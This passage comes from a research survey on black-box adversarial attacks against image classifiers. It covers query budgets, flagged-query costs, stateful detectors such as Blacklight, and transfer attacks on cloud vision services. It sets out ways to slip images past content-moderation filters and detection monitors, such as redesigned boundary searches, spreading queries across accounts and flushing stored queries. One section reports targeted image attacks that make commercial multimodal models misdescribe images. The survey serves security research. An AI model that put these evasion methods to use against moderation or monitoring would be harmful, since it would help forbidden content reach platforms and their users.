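| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 | 390 | 103 |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | – | – |

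Within each norm, the original attacks rank the same by flagged queries as by total queries. The ranking changes only after the redesign, when OPT goes from the worst of the four L2 attacks to better than the original HopSkipJump and both versions of Sign-OPT.

The redesign replaces the binary search for the decision boundary. In the earlier example, bisecting between the original and a misclassified image at distance 8 took ten queries, about half of which would be flagged. The attacker can instead start at distance 8 and move inward in steps of 0.01 until a query is flagged. This can take 800 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to take steps of about 0.28 until a query is flagged, then search the last interval in steps of 0.01, which takes at most about 57 queries, two of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from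 which an egg can be dropped without breaking, given only a few eggs.

OPT benefits most because it spends almost all its queries measuring distances. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump use most of their queries only to test which side of the boundary a point is on. About half of those queries are flagged, and the attacker can't reduce that share without already knowing where the boundary lies. The redesigned HopSkipJump therefore estimates the gradient as OPT does. The Boundary Attack doesn't benefit because it never measures a distance.

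By the table's figures, the redesigned HopSkipJump costs less than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio lies inside Debenedetti and colleagues' estimated range, so their evidence doesn't show whether the redesign is worthwhile for L2 attacks. The benefit is much clearer for RayS, because the redesigned version sends only about 60 more queries in total and has 141 fewer flagged.

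They also tested both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 photographs and only whole-number pixel values. At a median perturbation of 32/255, which is noticeable, the original needed 225 queries per image, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, the attacker would need 25 accounts per image with the original and 12 with the redesigned version. These account numbers are a projection, because the detector charged the same for every query, flagged or not.

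Score-based attacks look worse by this measure. They need fewer queries, but they usually start from the original forbidden image, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. Bhagoji and colleagues needed about 200 queries to get a picture past Clarifai's moderation models. Under the same rule, those queries would use up as many as 29 accounts.

### Storing queries and looking for near-duplicates

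A service can also try to detect attacks from the queries themselves, since most query attacks send many almost identical images and ordinary customers seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection, in which the service stores recent queries and checks whether each new one is suspiciously similar to them.

In their version, a neural network converts each image into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the same image, so that simple edits would not hide the resemblance. For every new query, the service finds the 50 most similar images that the same account has sent and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would cause a false alarm. That rate, which they acknowledge may still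 be too high, would close a customer's account about once per 1,000 ordinary images.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran two targeted label-only attacks against this detector on CIFAR-10. NES took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries. This is the highest rate possible, because the service clears the stored images after each alarm and needs 50 new ones before it can make another comparison. An attacker who lost an account at each alarm would need 288 accounts to alter one image with the Boundary Attack.

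An attack that finishes within 50 queries can't set off this detector. DPAttack's median against ResNet-50 was 39 queries.

An attacker might try to keep using a single account by waiting for the service to delete old queries. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested attacks against their detector, the most effective one set off 97 alarms per image. They calculated that if the service keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting each time the attack is about to set off an alarm takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the service keeps each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with unrelated pictures, but this takes about 970,000 queries. At Google's 2019 price, that raises the cost of attacking one image from about $20 to $1,500.

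To catch an attacker who has many accounts, *Blacklight* compares each query with those from all customers. To make this fast, the service stores a short fingerprint of each image. It first rounds pixel values to steps of 50 grey levels, which erases most of the tiny changes that attacks make. It then slides a window along the list of values and turns the contents at each position into a hash, a number that reveals nothing about the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 3,053 windows of length 20. The service keeps 50 of the hashes and flags a query if more than 25 match those of any one earlier query. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 windows, so most of the fingerprint stays the same.

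In tests on four image collections, *Blacklight* detected all five attacks every time. Detection took an average of two to seven queries, except for the Boundary Attack, which took 19 to 48. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images caused false alarms. The service refuses to answer the queries it flags instead of closing accounts, and when it did this, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

The same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector when the attacker continued after each alarm. The detector flagged under 2% of attack queries, which is about the rate that one alarm per 51 queries would produce. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much the results depend on whether losing an account stops the attacker.

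False alarms are a bigger problem when customers have good reason to send similar pictures. Stills from a security camera, for example, may differ only in a passing figure. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second test, based on how scores change over time. The system collects groups of at least 15 similar queries and tracks, within each group, the score of the class predicted for the first image. In a series of camera stills, this score should vary without a pattern. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so successive scores tend to be related, and a standard statistical test can detect this. The service can use the test even if it returns only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

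They mixed attack queries with 5,000 distinct photographs and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned to this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and score history | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

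Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. The rate was much lower in its own tests because those collections had few near-duplicates. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed at least a third of the attack queries. Designers usually settle this kind of trade-off by choosing a threshold by hand. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for it.

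The score history clearly helps, but the exact false-alarm rates are uncertain. Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that the system flags and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The rate also reached 9% for one attack on ImageNet, although the abstract gives 6% as the maximum. Detection took up to 45 queries on average there, so a very short attack might again finish before it is detected.

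Attackers who adapt their queries to the detector have weakened stateful defences, though often at the price of more queries or more visible noise.

Stateful detection also works against the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned, because a slow search toward the boundary replaces a few flagged queries with hundreds of harmless-looking ones, each almost identical to the last. Their query metric does not account for such detectors, so an attacker facing both kinds of monitoring would have to balance the risk of sending flagged queries against the risk of sending many similar ones.

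### What transfer attacks cost instead

An attacker who already has a surrogate model can prepare an image without querying the service, so the service has no queries to charge for or store. Lee and colleagues name two earlier costs, suitable training data and the computing needed to train the surrogate. Downloading a trained network avoids most of these costs for ordinary photographs, but for indecent images or malware the attacker may first have to collect and label examples.

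Each image in a transfer attack also takes computing time on the attacker's own machine, which a query count of zero leaves out. An attack with 100 gradient steps and four surrogates needs 400 forward passes and 400 backward passes per image. The attacker needs suitable hardware for this but pays no fee per step, whereas in a query attack the service runs the model and bills the attacker for it.

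Transfer attacks also fail more often, and on a content filter each failure is a blocked upload. Debenedetti and colleagues describe these attacks as making no flagged queries, which is true while the attacker prepares the image, but the filter may still block the upload itself. If one image in five gets through, the attacker can expect four blocked uploads before the first success, far fewer than the 79 flagged queries of the redesigned RayS. This suits an attacker who has many images and doesn't mind which one gets through. It is less useful for posting one particular image, since a second attempt with similar surrogates may fail for the same reason.

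Defending against transfer attacks can make a model less accurate. Stateful detection misses work done on the attacker's machine, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined it with ensemble adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a strong untargeted transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the model's error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

Training a surrogate on the target's own labels requires querying the target. The attacker needs examples of both allowed and forbidden content, and the forbidden ones will be flagged. If half of the 800 queries in the 2016 Amazon test had been flagged, the attacker would have needed 58 accounts at seven violations per account. The redesigned RayS needs 12 accounts per image, so the surrogate would have required fewer accounts in total for five or more images, provided its images transferred reliably. However, those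 800 queries were enough for handwritten digits, and Debenedetti and colleagues did not measure how many flagged queries are needed to imitate a real content filter.

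## Which deployed systems each class was said to represent, and later tests

Query prices and account bans matter only where a service accepts uploaded files. The attack papers of 2016 to 2018 claimed relevance to a wider range of systems, from an adult-content detector to a self-driving car.

### The claimed targets

An attack can work on the system its paper names only if the system returns the output the attack needs, the attacker can send enough inputs, and the classifier receives those inputs unchanged. The table applies these conditions.

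| Paper | System named | Does it return the output needed? | Can the attacker send enough exact inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Remotely hosted classifiers | Yes, labels | Yes, thousands |
| Chen and colleagues (ZOO) | Mobile apps and public image services | Seldom a score for every class | Doubtful: up to millions, with changes too fine for image files |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Clarifai's adult-content detector | Yes, the probability | Yes, for a fee |
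| Ilyas and colleagues | Google Cloud Vision | Yes, scores for some classes | Yes, for a fee |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Google Photos | Yes, labels in order | Doubtful: millions |
| Brendel and colleagues | Face identification | Usually a match or a refusal | Only if it accepts image files |
| Brendel and colleagues | Alexa and Cortana | Only a reply or an action | Not through a microphone |
| Brendel and colleagues | Autonomous cars | Only the way the car drives | Not through a camera |

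The claims about hosted services are the best supported. Clarifai's detector has only two classes, so a single probability gives the full output that the query-limited attack assumes is available. Ilyas and colleagues tested that attack on Inception-v3 rather than on Clarifai's detector, but Bhagoji and colleagues had already fooled Clarifai's moderation models by querying them.

Google Photos returns the output a label-only attack needs, but the attack in the paper that named it as an example took a median of 2.7 million queries. At one query per second, an attacker would have to upload nearly identical pictures for a month. Recent label-only attacks, which need thousands of queries or fewer, suit Google Photos much better.

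### The car

Brendel and colleagues imagine a car that reads an altered stop sign as a 200 km/h speed limit. An attacker who used the Boundary Attack to make such a sign at a real intersection would, for each query, have to print a sign, mount it and wait for the car to drive up. If each query took five minutes, the 5,601 queries that reduced the perturbation to about two grey levels in the published example would take 19 days without a break, and the 1.2 million queries of a full run would take more than 11 years.

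The attacker also never sees the label and can't reliably infer it from the car's behavior. A car that drives on may have misclassified the sign or not detected it, and a car that stops may be reacting to the vehicle in front.

Unlimited time would not solve the problem, because a camera never records exactly the same pixels twice. Once the perturbation is down to two grey levels, a 1% step changes the pixel values by about 0.02 of a level. A passing cloud changes them far more, so it would affect the car's response more than the attacker's last edit would.

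The attack therefore requires a copy of the classifier on a test bench, where the attacker can feed it stored images. But an attacker who has removed the computer from a car may also be able to read the scores or even the weights, and would then have no reason to use only the labels.

The adversarial image must also work when seen through a camera. In the lab, the attack changes every pixel of one photograph, including the sky and the trees, but an attacker on a real road can change only the sign. That change has to work at many distances and angles and in different light. LabSix had already needed millions of queries per image just to make the attack work under rotation.

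Papernot and colleagues also open with a stop sign, which they altered digitally so that a network read it as a yield sign. They acknowledge that a real attack would require changing the physical sign, perhaps with stickers or paint, and that the danger is to a car "without failsafes".

An attacker could more plausibly use a surrogate model, testing a pattern on it under any number of simulated views, then putting up one sign and hoping that it transfers. The self-driving car, which Brendel and colleagues used to argue for decision-based attacks, is therefore a better example of a target for transfer-based attacks.

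### Attackers who need no small perturbation

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can also knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow down.

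Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticise the literature on defences. They found well over fifty papers that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small norm limit. They looked for real attackers who face such a limit, but could not find a convincing case in which the changed input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the audience will accept cropping or a large border. A spammer can compose a message from scratch. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that looks natural to the guards, and a thief unlocking a stolen phone can hold anything in front of it.

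Voice assistants come closer, but only if somebody is listening, because otherwise the attacker doesn't need to hide the command. The device must also carry out the command without an audible reply that would reveal the attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network, which was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 at every pixel. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which left it readable, and repeated this until the network made a mistake. This took a median of six queries. The attack needs only labels, so it is decision-based in the usual sense. It needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack because it doesn't try to keep the change small. Many of the queries counted in attack papers are therefore spent on keeping the change small, which some attackers don't need to do.

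An attacker who is free to choose the input may not have to alter it. If a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary images, an attacker who tries them at random will find a mistake after 20 attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. They found people doing something similar for fun with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users fooled it with things such as a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

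Most of this evidence consists of imagined scenarios, which Gilmer and colleagues themselves call sketches. One of the scenarios also allows for the attacks they criticize. A harasser who wants to post a particular compromising photograph must keep the person recognizable, which a small perturbation does, though the harasser could equally use a large one. Because a platform might ban the account after the first blocked upload, Gilmer and colleagues think limited query access may be a reasonable assumption in this scenario.

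In the paper, Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors' suggestion that a classifier with more mistakes should be easier to attack. He argues that for security, the number of mistakes usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Adversarial examples often have these properties, whereas a granola bar that fools one app may not fool another. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may help security later. His argument is a good reason to study transfer, but it doesn't show that an attacker would choose an adversarial example when an easier trick works.

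### The evidence from practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. Their evidence is relevant to all three classes, even though the title, taken literally, doesn't exclude query attacks such as the Boundary Attack, which never computes a gradient.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority simply looked different from anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

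Neither search could have found every attack. Victims may not notice or report an adversarial example, and the phishing data includes only pages about which the detector was uncertain. That data would probably include a decision-based attack that stops just past the boundary, but not a transferred page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

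Their description of Facebook's spam detection counts more heavily against query attacks. The system combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layers, which few events reach. The system's response draws on several layers and is delayed. A spammer therefore gets no prompt label for each message and cannot send thousands of test messages without encountering the first layers, so the system fails both tests in the table of claims.

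Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. Submission time is a rough measure of effort, but the result suggests that an attack with few queries can require many hours of human work. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they reviewed from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

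*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same criticism to another field, network intrusion detection. Outsiders are not supposed to be able to query these detection systems, and the features the systems measure are so closely linked that an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper describes blind changes, made without queries or knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack.

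The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to decide which positions to change, then tests various candidates. The paper argues that an attacker without gradients could pick the candidates at random and keep the best one, as in fuzzing, a common way to test software by feeding it random variations. This is essentially a score-based attack. But the paper also finds that the gradient is effective at identifying the important positions, so a random search would probably need many more tries.

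### Transfer to four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), the most systematic test of transfer attacks on real services, Mao, Fu and colleagues sent altered photographs to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). They combined nine attacks with different surrogates to get 180 settings, and applied each setting to 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 images. They used another 36,000 images to test whether the services could be made to misidentify a person's gender.

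It was difficult to judge whether an attack had succeeded because these services return several labels, some more general than others. For one picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels that each service used for each class. They ignored labels with scores below 50% on Google and AWS, or below 10% on Baidu and Aliyun, and counted an image as misclassified if no correct label remained. An attack can succeed under this rule by lowering the scores of the correct labels below the threshold, without adding a wrong label.

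The table gives their results for objects. The averages cover ResNet surrogates only. The column for the fast gradient sign method is an estimate from their regression, which assumes that the method's advantage is the same on every service.

| Service | Misclassified, average of nine attacks | Misclassified, fast gradient sign method | Misclassified, selected random noise | Same wrong label as the surrogate, average |
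|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | about 30% | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | about 26% | 36.7% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | about 14% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | about 14% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

On gender, the average error rates were between 3% and 12% on the three services that offered this function.

The random noise attack did better on every service than the estimate for the fast gradient sign method, even though it uses no gradient. To make the noise, Mao and colleagues shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate, with at most 1,000 tries. They conclude that the L2 size of a perturbation matters more for transfer than its L-infinity size.

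The services may also have been poor at recognizing noisy photographs. Noise of this kind has an RMSD of about 25 grey levels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, noise that was only slightly stronger had caused many errors, even though it was not selected on any surrogate. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore have little to do with weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share.

The last column also warrants caution, because Mao and colleagues count any image that receives the same wrong label from the service as from the surrogate, even if the attacker did not choose that label. They take the results as evidence that targeted attacks can succeed on real services, contrary to Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But the two attacks that aimed for a chosen label had lower rates than most of the others.

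Some laboratory findings carried over to the services, including that attacks with a single gradient step transfer better than those with many. Others did not. Simpler surrogates were not reliably better, since deeper and shallower ResNets worked about equally well for object classification and the second deepest of four VGG networks worked best. Using a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet made the services slightly less likely to misclassify an image but more likely to give the same wrong label as the surrogate.

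None of the nine attacks used momentum, random resizing or several surrogates at once, techniques that had greatly improved transfer in earlier tests. Mao and colleagues treat their averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect, and a skilled attacker could probably have done better.

### Commercial multimodal models

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to multimodal large language models, which accept images along with text and answer in text. These services suit transfer attacks because a user can upload an exact file and the attacker doesn't need to query the model while making the image. The attacks are usually targeted, meaning they try to make the model describe the altered image as a different one chosen by the attacker.

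*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested this on 1,000 image pairs, using the prompt "Describe this image." An attack counted as a success only if the answer scored at least 0.9 for similarity to the target. The table compares the paper's method, FRA-Attack, with the earlier M-Attack.

| Model | M-Attack, success | FRA-Attack, success | FRA-Attack, average similarity |
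|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1% | 12.1% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% | 5.2% | 0.55 |

Letting a model reason before answering did not consistently protect it. With reasoning enabled, FRA-Attack's success rate fell slightly to 3.3% on GPT-5.4, but rose to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and to 4.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

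These rates depend heavily on the threshold. On Claude Opus 4.6, the average similarity was 0.61, although only 12.1% of answers reached 0.9. If scores run from 0 to 1, these figures imply that the same images would have a success rate of at least about 50% under a threshold of 0.3.

This makes it hard to interpret much higher figures from other papers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The attack may be better, but a lower threshold could also account for much of the difference. A 2025 paper claims "over 90% success rate" on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in its title. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), which cites that paper, attempts the harder task of finding a single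 perturbation that works on many images, and reports that such perturbations also transfer to commercial models.

Overfitting to the surrogate is still a concern. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods to their use of only the surrogate's final layer, which may represent the image in a way specific to that model.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the ordinary browser versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a GPT model, which it labels GPT-5 in some places and GPT-5.5 in others. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The attack only partly worked on a picture of a bird, shifting the descriptions toward metallic or scissor-like features. These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that the attack can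 work through the interface ordinary customers use.

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released newer models than the ones in these tests. The reported rates may not hold for them, but a new version is not necessarily harder to fool. The attack that had a 69.2% success rate on Claude 4.6 succeeded more often on that model's successor.

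## How the three-way division has been revised since 2019

Brendel and colleagues defined their classes in 2017 to show where a new attack belonged. In 2019, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong and colleagues used almost the same classes to organize a test of 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers, most of them defended. They called the gradient-based class "white-box" and treated transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks as the three kinds of black-box attack. These names are still used, but many newer attacks belong to two classes, and surveys disagree about which classes count as black-box.

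### A benchmark and a government taxonomy

Dong and colleagues' benchmark tested each defence against every class of attack, including classes that the defence's designers had not claimed it could resist. They found that randomized defences generally held up better than others against attacks that rely on query feedback, contrary to what Brendel and colleagues had expected of decision-based attacks.

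Dong and colleagues' definitions mix two kinds of information. A transfer-based attacker has the training data, while score-based and decision-based attackers have the target's answers to a limited number of queries. An attacker can have both. For example, P-RGF, which their benchmark lists as score-based, uses a surrogate to improve gradient estimates made from the target's scores.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, numbered AI 100-2. It names two main classes of black-box evasion, score-based and decision-based, and discusses transfer separately as another way to attack with restricted access. This arrangement avoids treating transfer as a kind of model output.

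The rest of the scheme fits transfer attacks less well. The main diagram in NIST's 2025 taxonomy connects black-box evasion to query access, which a pure transfer attack doesn't need. The text lists transfer among the black-box methods, but it also says that gray-box attackers are commonly assumed to have data with the same distribution as the training data. By that standard, most transfer tests between ImageNet networks were gray-box. The text also states that Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates with "score-based queries", although they kept only the labels.

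### Starting a query attack from a surrogate's image

A transfer attack that fails may still bring the image closer to the target's decision boundary. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) used such failures as starting points for score-based attacks. The attacker first computes an adversarial image on several surrogates and sends it to the target. If the image fools the target, the attack has taken one query. If not, the attacker starts a score-based attack from that image instead of the original, but still measures the permitted perturbation from the original.

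They tested this with two query attacks, NES and AutoZOOM, aiming for the class to which the target model gave the lowest probability. The table gives total queries divided by the number of successes, so its figures include queries for images where the attack failed.

| Target's dataset | Transferred at once | Query attack | Queries per success, from the original | Queries per success, from the surrogates' image |
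|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

On the small images, much of the reduction in queries came from images that transferred at once, but the starting points also helped on the rest. On MNIST, they cut AutoZOOM's queries per success from 3,248 to 770 for images that did not transfer. Almost nothing transferred on ImageNet, so nearly all of the reduction there came from better starting points. Suya and colleagues report reductions of 32% and 23% on ImageNet, which contradicts their statement that queries fell by at least a third in every attack on an ordinary network.

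The method hardly helped against adversarially trained targets, saving less than 4% of queries in three of four tests and about 17% in the fourth. The surrogates were ordinary networks, so Suya and colleagues replaced them with two adversarially trained ones and attacked the robust CIFAR-10 model again. Direct transfer rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the saving with NES rose from 0.7% to 32.1%. Against an ordinary target, the same robust surrogates cut direct transfer from 63.6% to 18.4%. The researchers tried all 31 combinations of five surrogates and found none that transferred well to both kinds of target. An attacker therefore has to guess how the developer trained the model, which a black-box attacker is assumed not to know.

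The order in which an attacker targets images also affects how many queries the attack needs. When the attacker wanted any 10 adversarial images from a pool of 100 ImageNet photographs, attacking the most promising ones first took over 70% fewer queries than a random order. An average over all 100 photographs would overstate how many queries this attacker needs.

### Search directions from a surrogate

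A surrogate can also guide the search after it has begun. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, modified the Boundary Attack, which chooses its sideways steps entirely at random. At each step, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient and removes the part that points toward or away from the original image, leaving a sideways direction $g$. The attacker then mixes it with the random direction $u$:

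$$u' = (1-w)\,u + w\,g.$$

Both directions have length one, and $w$ reflects how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. The step is random at $w = 0$ and follows the surrogate completely at $w = 1$. Brunner and colleagues recommend values up to 0.5, so that a poor surrogate slows the attack without stopping it. An ordinary transfer attack lacks this protection, and one using the same surrogate succeeded on only 9% of images in their tests.

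The attack also uses two techniques that need no surrogate model. One replaces independent noise at each pixel with smooth random patterns, and the other makes larger changes where the current image differs most from the original. In tests of targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs, an attack was counted as successful once the perturbation's root-mean-square deviation fell below about 13 grey levels.

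| Aids to the Boundary Attack | Success within 5,000 queries | Within 10,000 | Within 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 69% | 85% |

The surrogate was the least useful of the three. Adding it to the other two lowered the median number of queries only from 5,485 to 5,432, and at 10,000 queries the attack did slightly better without it. Brunner and colleagues suspected that the surrogate was too weak.

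Their entry in a 2018 competition supports this explanation. The targets were strongly defended models, the attacker had 1,000 queries per image, and one of the two surrogates was adversarially trained. Smooth noise reduced the median L2 perturbation from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the surrogates reduced it to 9.5. The entry came second among targeted attacks, even though most winning teams used much larger collections of surrogates.

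Suya and colleagues were sceptical of using surrogate gradients this way. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the surrogate's and target's gradients were almost perpendicular, as Liu and colleagues had found on ImageNet. But even a match this weak can save queries. An attacker with access to scores would need roughly 15 to 240 random directions, at two queries each, to estimate the target's gradient as closely as one of Liu and colleagues' surrogates does. Computing the surrogate's gradient requires no queries. However, its errors may be similar at every step, whereas the errors of fresh random estimates partly cancel.

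The attacker can also retrain the surrogates on the queries from a score-based attack, since each query produces an image paired with the target's output. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested this as well, but concluded that of its ideas for combining the two kinds of attack, only the better starting points were generally useful. Retraining did help considerably against the robust MNIST model, where it made the ordinary surrogates more like the robust target.

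### Four questions about the attacker

By the time of *SoK*, the 2023 survey of 164 attacks, there were enough mixed attacks to make a classification by method awkward. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker has, using four questions:

- Can the attacker query the target before submitting the final image?
- Does each answer contain a label, the top-k scores or all the scores?
- How far does the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely?
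- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

"Overlap" means sharing the same kinds of image and label, so two separate samples of the same kind of photograph overlap completely. A downloaded model complicates the last two questions. An attacker who has only a pretrained ImageNet network counts as having no data of their own, but the overlap depends on the data the network was trained on.

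Applied to attacks from earlier years, the questions separate some that share a class and show what others have in common.

| Attack | Queries first? | Answer | Overlap with the target's data | Attacker's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained from MNIST seeds, 2016 | Yes | Label | Complete | Too little |
| Momentum attack between ImageNet networks, 2017 | No | – | Complete, through the surrogate | None |
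| ZOO, 2017 | Yes | All scores | None | None |
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | Yes | Label | None | None |
| Surrogate starting points, 2019 | Yes | All scores | Complete, through the surrogates | None |

The attackers in the first and fourth rows both use labels, but only one of them has suitable seed images. ZOO and the 2019 hybrid attack both use all the scores, but only the hybrid attacker has a model trained on the same kind of data as the target.

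The four questions give 24 possible attackers, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. The gaps include every case where the attacker has plenty of data but it overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case, because anyone can collect many somewhat similar images but few can sample from a company's private training data. Someone attacking a medical classifier, for example, might have all of ImageNet but no scans. Transfer results obtained with shared data may be a poor guide to how well this attacker would do.

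### One attack for the commonest kind of answer

Top-k scores have also received little attention, even though many commercial services return them. Clarifai's models, for instance, return scores for at most 200 classes. Among the 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues found only one designed for top-k scores, the partial-information attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018.

A later attempt to improve on the 2018 attack adapted Square Attack to a target that returns only the top label and its score. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, the new attack did much better than the 2018 one but usually did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack. SignFlip keeps the target class as the top label throughout and would work the same way if the service returned no score.

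An attacker who has the score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so this result does not show that the score is useless. The test compares two algorithms, and researchers have put far more work into the label-only kind. Suya and colleagues also report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores succeeded on nearly all images. A partial score should allow a success rate between these two, but nobody yet knows how high.

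Some model outputs still fall between these finer categories. In *SoK*, top-k means labels with scores, so a list of labels without scores has no separate category. Brunner and colleagues used such a list to attack Google Cloud Vision. They altered a photograph of a person and required the top label to contain the word "bear" while no label on the list mentioned a person, face or skin. After 346 queries they had an image that met both conditions, though its perturbation was still visible. The attack was decision-based because it ignored the scores, but it used more than one hard label per query.

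### Comparisons on equal terms

A new attack may appear better than an old one only because its attacker has more resources. ODS-RGF, published in 2020, uses surrogate gradients to choose search directions for a score-based attack. Its inventors reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison but gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, using them only to produce starting images. They then ran Square Attack on the images that failed to transfer.

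| Attack | Use of the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, hybrid version | First attempt by transfer | 100% | 117 |

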